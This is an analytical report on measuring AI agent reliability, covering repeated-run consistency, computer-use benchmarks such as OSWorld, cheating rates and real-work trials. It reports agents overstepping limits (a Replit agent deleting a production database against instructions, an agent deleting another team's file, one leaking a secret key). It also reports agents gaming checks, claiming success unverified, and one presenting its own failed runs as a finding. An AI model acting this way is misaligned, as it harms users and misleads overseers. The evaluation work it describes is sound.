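Agents mostly succeed again on tasks where they have succeeded before, so requiring repeated success shortens their time horizons less than simple compounding would suggest. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría's 2026 analysis of METR's data found that the task length at which four runs in a row have an even chance of all succeeding is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, averaged over many models. If every run were an independent draw from GPT-5's success curve, the four-run horizon would be nearly 8 times shorter.

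This is useful for automating a job that recurs in exactly the same form. It is less useful for new jobs, and even small changes can make a job new. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of consistency at once, using 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

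Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the estimated chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. A small difference on one try can become a large one on sixteen:

| Model | One try | At least one success in 16 | All 16 correct |
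|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time (0.978^16). Instead, its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it consistently got wrong. But failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on just one of their four questions. To find out whether an agent can do a certain kind of job, a scorer therefore has to test it on different jobs of that kind as well as repeat the same one.

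Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their calibration models had got wrong, and they gave the models no tools, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often models fail at everyday requests. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the result most relevant to agents that have to read a screen.

There is also no human score to compare it with. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they did not see the variants or answer any question repeatedly. If their errors were independent, a person would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, which would make the real figure higher. Still, a model that scores below 100% on this test is not necessarily less reliable than a person.

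### Rephrased tasks, warning signs and costly failures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton, is the broadest attempt so far to measure agents' reliability separately from their success rate. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve measures across the four. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 validation questions of GAIA and 26 of the 50 original airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors.

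Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of dates and data fields, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model checked the records of the runs for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

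The paper's consistency measure is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. It is 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside a success rate. An early version of the paper calculated this measure incorrectly, which is a reason to check the date of any consistency score quoted from the paper.

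Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording the request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. An airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading may do no harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to start a different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

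How much harm an inconsistent agent does depends on whether people can predict its failures. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to decide which tasks to check.

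Discrimination, the ability to tell likely failures from likely successes, can make a mediocre agent usable. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks, fails 20 and marks 30 as doubtful, including 18 of the failures. A person can then review only those 30 and accept the other 70, of which 97% are successes. In the Princeton tests, recent models were much better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Anyone who plans to review only the doubtful cases should therefore first test discrimination on the kind of work the agent will do.

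The last part is how much harm failures do. Newer models broke rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the rare case that matters most can be lost in an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason. They cite an incident in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. One such failure could outweigh the savings from hundreds of successful runs.

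These results are only indirect evidence about multi-day work. GAIA's questions are short, and the study used one scaffold per benchmark and included no models released in late 2026. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that reliability will improve as fast as time horizons have.

### Cheating that counts as success

Every measure so far uses the score of a run without checking whether the agent cheated. An agent that cheats can get the same score each time without doing the work, so repeating the task won't expose it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

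*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. Faisal also reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

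Cheating here includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A program that measured only the free space would have recorded a success.

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. An average of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. For someone whose work resembles that one scenario, 20% would be the relevant figure. We also can't subtract these rates from a model's success rate on other tasks, because opportunities to cheat vary by task.

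Runs in which a model cheats affect how far to trust its time horizon. METR screens its runs for cheating before it publishes a horizon, but many other benchmarks rely on an automatic score alone. Screening probably makes little difference for a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, but if a model cheats in most of its runs, an unscreened horizon could mainly measure how easy the tests are to fool.

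## Testing agents that operate a computer through its screen

METR's time horizons mostly describe agents that write code and type commands, but much office work happens in graphical programs, such as an expenses portal or a video editor. Steinhardt did not limit his guess to programming, so a fair test has to include this kind of work. Computer-use agents do it through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would.

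### Why clicking was harder than coding

The loop is the same as for other agents, except that the model receives screenshots. It outputs an action, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing text or scrolling. The scaffold carries out the action, waits briefly for the program to respond, and sends back a new screenshot.

When an agent clicks slightly off target, the click may do nothing or open the wrong menu, and the agent has to work out what happened from the next screenshot. In coding, by contrast, a mistyped command usually produces an error message. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of AppAgent, a smartphone agent that could identify the right button and still narrowly miss it. Such misses used to be very common. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the researchers behind OSWorld, the best-known benchmark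 for computer use, traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Models have since become much better at this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a particular item in a screenshot, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Screen work also takes many steps. Agents average about 30 steps per task on the first version of OSWorld, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on its successor. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never recovered from a mistake would finish 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step ones.

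Agents have fewer chances to recover from mistakes in screen work than in programming. A programmer can run the tests after each change and go back to an earlier version if something breaks. But an expenses portal may accept a claim with the wrong account code without warning, and an agent can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

### OSWorld's first two years

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released *OSWorld* in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in real programs, including web browsers, office software and image editors. Before each task, a script puts a virtual computer into a fixed state. In one task, the agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document, so the script opens the document and moves the cursor to the ninth line. When the agent stops, a second script checks the result, whatever steps the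 agent took.

At first, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. The tasks were short, taking people a median of about two minutes, like those in WebArena, on which GPT-4 had scored 14% in 2023.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the best agent had reached 60.76% by July 2025. It also describes a correction of the benchmark, in which about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 problems. Scores still depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% or 23.0% on its own, depending on how many steps it could take, and 56.0% inside a scaffold designed for computer use.

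Scores passed the human figure of 72% early in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March, and by June the five leading models that R&D World (2026) compared scored between 78.7% and 85.4%, according to their makers' own documents. These models may not have overtaken people, however, because the human figure comes from the original study, before the correction. Some of the mistakes recorded in that study may have been faults in the checking scripts, so people might well do better on the corrected tasks.

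Web navigation has improved too, but progress on websites does not guarantee progress on a desktop. gentic.news lists a score of 88.2% for the agent UI-TARS-2 on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, but only about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop test. The same agent can therefore look far more or less capable depending on which score is quoted.

### Longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0

An agent that can do two-minute tasks may still fail at tasks that take hours, so XLANG Lab built a much harder benchmark, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the tasks in the earlier version.

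In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, collects receipts from an email account, matches them to bank charges, and finds the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the agent must do. The documents contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

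The benchmark has about 27 checkpoints per task and two scores. The completion rate, or binary score, is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average credit for checkpoints passed. If all checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that missed one of 27 on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a completion rate of zero.

GPT-6 Astra's best-known result is a partial score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access, and OpenAI gave no completion rate, so they don't show that Astra finished nearly three quarters of the jobs. The times come from simulations of how long each step would take, so they don't show that Astra needs less than half the time a person does.

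The table compares Astra's score with others from Steel.dev, a software vendor that tracks results on this benchmark. A dash marks a figure not included here.

| Agent | Who ran the test | Partial score | Tasks completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 49.5% | 13.0% | June 2026 version |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% | June 2026 version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | – |
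| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 65.7% | – | August version, offline tasks only |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August version |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | – | August version, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – | August version, offline tasks only |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | August version, with changes to tasks and grading |

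The agents with partial scores between 66% and 78% completed 28% to 42% of the tasks, so Astra probably completed about a third. The two scores can also rank agents differently, as with Sai, which has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but a lower completion rate. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, while Epoch AI charts the completion rate. The completion rate is the right measure for claims about handing over whole jobs.

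The model makers' partial scores have held up fairly well when others ran the tests. Snorkel AI's 62.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol almost matches the 62.6% that OpenAI reported at launch, and its 68.3% for Claude Opus 5 is about two points below Anthropic's figure. However, Snorkel AI and Simular both helped create the benchmark, and Steel.dev notes that tests by unconnected groups are still rare. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced better computer use, but late that month Steel.dev's table had no score for either model.

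In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. Simular's own figure for Sai is $15.70 per attempt, or $56 per completed task. Neither figure includes the cost of having a person check which tasks the agent completed.

Models still do worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model in XLANG Lab's comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any task that takes longer.

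### How agents fail, and how to see it in a log

A score does not show whether an agent clicked in the wrong place or lost track of the task, so a scorer also has to read the log of screenshots and actions. The examples below come from *OSWORLD 2.0*, which found that agents rarely failed at basic clicking or coding.

In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement kept moving around the screen. The agent chose the right point to click to close it, but the pop-up moved before the click happened. The log can distinguish this failure from a misreading of the screen, because the click would have hit its target in the previous screenshot, whereas a click based on a misreading would miss even there. Misreading is still a real weakness, and visual errors also caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. But a model that read every screenshot correctly would still have missed the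 moving button, so evaluations should count the two kinds of failure separately.

Agents also lose track of the task. In a purchasing task, a message in the team chat replaced an earlier rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the choice of vendors. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one colleague's approval. Reviewers can find this kind of failure by looking for messages that the agent never opened, and for amounts or names that it read correctly early on but typed differently later.

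Other runs end too soon. In the expenses task, an agent read the rules, compared the receipts with the bank charges and submitted the claim without checking that the fields and attachments were correct. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted incomplete forms instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. The sign of this failure is that the agent reports success in its final message without first checking the finished work.

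One agent, faced with an unexpected prompt, repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Such repetition is easy to detect because the same action recurs without useful change on the screen. One of the 2023 agents usually failed this way, but XLANG Lab found that repetition now rarely takes up more than 2% of a model's steps. A more common problem is that an agent varies its actions without making progress. Claude Opus 4.7 spent a long run searching and editing in a presentation program, and ended with pictures that only resembled the animation the user had asked for. A search for duplicate actions would miss that run, so it is better to check whether the agent passes new checkpoints as the run continues.

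Some agents do things that nobody asked for. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as instructed, but included a file containing a secret access key. Another found only about 398 megabytes of free disk space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. The requested result can be perfect even then, so the scorer has to compare the whole machine before and after the run.

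OpenAI measured this tendency on tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, against 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. The drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is encouraging, but the comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 deserves less weight because OpenAI designed the test.

A single run can contain several of these errors, and the most visible one may not be what caused the failure. For each difficulty built into a task, XLANG Lab therefore recorded whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never really faced it. For example, an agent that can't log in to the bank's website never gets to match receipts, so its failure doesn't show that it is bad at matching them.

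Most of these errors would do less harm if agents caught them, but recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's steps in XLANG Lab's analysis.

### When the test is wrong

Some problems that XLANG Lab fixed in 2025 had made agents look worse than they were. One instruction, to fill all blank cells in a spreadsheet, could have meant every empty cell or only those in a certain range. Another was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the checking script accepted only one treatment of the empty line between them. Scripts also rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the right answer in an unexpected way. Some websites had changed since the tasks were written, and some blocked the agent as a bot. So part of the rise in scores since 2024 probably comes from better tests.

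Loose checks can pass an agent that did the task wrong. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a script that checks only the places along the way, so an agent could get credit for a driving route. XLANG Lab looked for such loopholes by having people do the tasks and by studying agents' runs, but it expects agents to find more over time.

A less obvious problem is that agents can do many of these tasks without using the screen much. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its steps on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split most of its steps about equally between those methods and the visible interface. Across 216 runs, the two models bypassed the interface on about a third of tasks.

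Whether this is a fault depends on the claim being tested. Steinhardt's guess is about work, and an employer may not care whether the agent clicked on a cell or changed the file behind it. To test a claim about operating a computer through its screen, a scorer should give the agent only a mouse and keyboard. Shortcuts can also cause errors. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

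Scores from different setups may not be comparable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tested an agent that could type commands as well as click, while most official results come from agents that mainly click. It also used one model, with the same settings, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of the parts that a script can't check. Those parts make up only about 12% of the total score, but using a different model to judge them would be safer. Before comparing two OSWorld 2.0 scores, a scorer should check whether they used the same version, tasks, tools, step limit and grader.

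### How far behind coding

METR's July 2025 study compared time horizons across several kinds of work, using results from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most.

Horizons for computer use grew at a similar rate to those for software and reasoning, which doubled every two to six months, and about every four months on METR's own software tasks. Not everything METR examined grew this fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system, for example, doubled about every 20 months. METR put computer use about two years behind software and reasoning. That fits the 50-fold gap between their horizons, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months each.

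METR warned that its estimate for OSWorld was very uncertain. It had overall scores but not scores by task length, so it assumed that success falls with length as steeply as it does on METR's software tasks. METR's public page still refers readers to the study containing this estimate for other kinds of work.

The same method gives a rough idea of what has happened since. If all tasks took people the typical time *t*, and an agent completed a share *s* of them, its 50% horizon would be

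t × 2^(ln(s / (1 − s)) / 0.6)

where 0.6 is the slope that METR assumed. For the original OSWorld, METR also divided human times by people's success rate, which makes *t* about 2.8 minutes.

| Result | Share completed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on OSWorld, April 2024 | 12% | 17 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, mid-2026 | 83.5% | 18 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
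| Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 with changes, September 2026 | 41.7% | 65 minutes |

The two estimates for Opus 4.8 agree surprisingly well, given that one set of tasks is 48 times as long as the other. The horizon grew from 17 seconds to 18 minutes in about 26 months, which is six doublings, or one roughly every four to five months.

On METR's software tasks, the horizon grew from 3.6 minutes in November 2023 to an hour in February 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, it would have passed 20 minutes around August 2024, which puts computer use about 22 months behind. Fable 5.1's estimate would reduce the delay to about 18 months, but Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading, so this is weak evidence that computer use is catching up.

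These horizons are probably too long. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives 12 to 17 minutes, depending on the tool setting, which implies that the model would complete 31% to 38% of half-hour tasks, but it completed no more than 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. The time a task takes people is also a poorer guide to difficulty here than in software. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, often because they required quick reactions or a careful look at an image.

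The completion rates support a firmer conclusion than the horizons do. Even in the most favorable test, the agent completed fewer than half of the jobs, which had a median length of 1.6 hours. A scorer can therefore say that computer use was improving quickly in late 2026 and was about a year and a half to two years behind coding. But the scorer should not count the 40-hour figure reported for software as evidence that agents can do several days of work through a screen.

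## Testing agents on real work and on tasks that need judgment

Even the hardest tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have checkpoints written in advance, but most paid work does not. A client decides whether to pay for a finished animation after looking at it, and a manager decides whether to fund a research proposal after reading it.

Evaluators can test agents on work like this by giving them projects that clients have already paid professionals to do. Experts can compare an agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, or the person who would use the result can say whether they accept it. These methods cost far more per task than scoring with a script, and people disagree about quality, so the samples tend to be small.

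### Why scores on tidy tasks may not carry over

In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR listed five differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it. An ordinary freelance job can differ from these tasks in all five ways.

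METR then broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored each task of a minute or longer by how many applied. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. This relationship can't safely be extrapolated to a research paper, but it does suggest that the suite provides little evidence about such work.

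No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin suggests that this should have been the headline result, since METR itself considered those tasks closer to real work. The criticism is fair about the level of ability but weaker about the trend, because METR found that success was rising at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. The newest model in that analysis came out in February 2025, so the 30% figure doesn't show the limits of agents in late 2026.

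Another of Witkin's points, which matters more for long tasks, is that METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its outside testers on problems in METR's code. Nobody has established that this ratio holds for longer work, but if it did, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take someone who knows the project 2 to 8 hours.

### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

Software is a good place to measure the gap between passing a test and doing the job, because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide which code to accept. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project, qualities that automatic tests mostly don't measure.

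In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. METR estimated that fixing a solution that had passed would take about 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks took people about 1.3 hours, so using the agent's code would still save time.

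METR followed this up in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. About half of those that had passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR adjusted the agents' results accordingly.

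So an agent that passes 80% of such a benchmark might get about 40% of its changes accepted. The comparison is a little harsh on the agents because they had one attempt, while a human contributor whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again. METR did not take the result as evidence of a fundamental limit. The changes also came from models released no later than 2025.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. In Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. The similarity to METR's "about half" doesn't show that nothing has changed, because the two figures come from different tasks, and METR's is a share of changes that had already passed their tests, while Cognition's is a share of all attempts.

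A more direct test of usefulness is to let developers do their normal work, allow AI on a random half of the tasks, and compare the times. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that later models speed them up materially, but it also explains why the method stopped working. Some developers did not want to work without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected it to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task became an unreliable measure. The true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggested.

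### Paid projects and blind comparisons

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) has the tasks closest in length to Steinhardt's guess. It collects 240 completed, paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game design. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. An agent gets the client's original brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

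In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. In nearly half of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in more than a third it was incomplete. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be 99 of the 240, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large increase in thirteen months, and much of it came with a single model, so a second group's measurement would be useful before relying on the exact number.

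The formula used earlier for computer-use agents gives a rough time horizon for this work. With a typical task length of 11.5 hours and 41.3% success,

11.5 × 2^(ln(0.413 / 0.587) / 0.6) = 7.7 hours.

The same calculation for October 2025 gives 10 minutes. The slope of 0.6 may be wrong for this kind of work. If success falls half as fast with project length, the newer figure drops to about 5 hours. With either slope, it is below the 16-hour minimum for Steinhardt's guess to count as correct. A long animation may be no harder for an agent than a short one, so a much better test would be the acceptance rate on projects that took professionals 16 to 40 hours.

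Blind comparison can produce very different results. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, tested models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. The tasks took people about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with the professionals' without knowing who had made it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

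The kind of work is part of the explanation. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, and they come with the necessary background, while many of the freelance projects require video, sound or 3D models. The judges also answer different questions, and an expert can prefer one of two reports but still be unwilling to send either to a client.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, asked workers whether AI output was good enough for tasks from their own jobs, and collected more than 17,000 evaluations of over 3,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people three to four hours, models succeeded about half the time in the spring of 2024 and about 65% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. This three-to-four-hour starting point is far above METR's software horizon for that date, which was well under an hour, but the growth is much slower. With METR's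 assumed slope, going from 50% to 65% is only about one doubling of task length in 15 months, while the software horizon doubled three or four times.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) calls this pattern a "rising tide", as opposed to "crashing waves", in which AI goes from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Output only had to be of minimally sufficient quality to count as a success, which helps explain the high starting point. The flat curve makes scoring by the 50% horizon difficult. If task length has little effect on success, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way, so it may be more honest to report the success rate itself.

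### What employers found on their own tasks

Epoch AI tested agents on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top scorers in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to an agent.

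Epoch would have rejected or revised the agents' work on every task behind that 65%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checker that looked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion would have found both. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read. Overall, Hong and colleagues found that the agents did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into workable experiments.

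Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capability.

This verdict is a bit less damning than it sounds, because Epoch removes tasks from the trial once AI can do them. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore always ones AI can't yet do. To measure change over time, a scorer should keep counting the retired tasks.

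OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November study of how coding agents speed up the company's own research, provides figures on a much larger scale. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

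If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is probably a little under three hours. The press reported a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks, roughly 14 times as long. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own staff would need, the gap between newcomers and insiders could account for much of the difference, and the two results may conflict less than they appear to.

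Naam compares horizons at 80% success and finds an even larger gap. Faisal reports Naam's figures for real work as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These benchmark estimates are partly extrapolations, since Naam derived them from the models' scores on Epoch's index.

Naam also discusses the objection that some requests from employees may be impossible. Suppose that 15% of requests can't be met by anyone, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, this makes its measured 80% horizon about five times shorter. A fair comparison would require knowing how often a colleague given the same request would have succeeded.

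### Tasks with no answer key

An employer's tasks mix routine work with judgment, which METR has tried to test more directly. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

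In September, METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). There is no single correct report to compare it with, so the grader has to judge whether the agent investigated something worth knowing and whether its evidence supports what it wrote. Two competent graders may disagree on both.

Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed AI evaluations that METR might use in its research, and staff rated the designs. The task is hard because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters, resist cheating and be practical to run. A well-written proposal can fail any of these requirements without containing an obvious error.

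Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both press accounts also report, in apparent contradiction, that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

The statements are consistent if the bar is a minimum standard of competence and METR would only spend time building a design that was considerably better than that. Many human research proposals are also competent but not good enough to carry out. But neither account defines the bar, and "not useful" is a stronger claim than "not good enough to use", since a rejected design can still give a researcher an idea. A scorer can most safely record that METR adopted none of the designs and that their quality had clearly improved. To call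 the task passed or failed, the scorer would have to use the definition of the bar in METR's own post.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already included a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, among the tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. The test uses a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. Such tests are easy to repeat because a program can compare the model's scores with the human ones. But the human ratings are treated as correct, so a model loses points if it marks an argument down for a real flaw that the raters missed. Agreement with experts is still worth measuring, though it would be a poor way to detect judgment better than theirs.

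METR has only a few judgment tasks, and the human times for its newer suite are mostly estimates. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress, but we can't convert it into a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are.

Progress on verifiable tasks has meanwhile continued. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on such tasks, based mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's results in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the evaluation, but METR approved the final text.

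### Very large projects with a built-in check

The most impressive work that agents have finished is far longer than any task in these tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days with one engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervising.

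That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 100 a minute over an eight-hour day. Nobody can review code that fast. Sumner could direct the work and look into problems, but most of the checking had to be automatic. A port is well suited to automatic checking because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so any difference in behavior points to a mistake.

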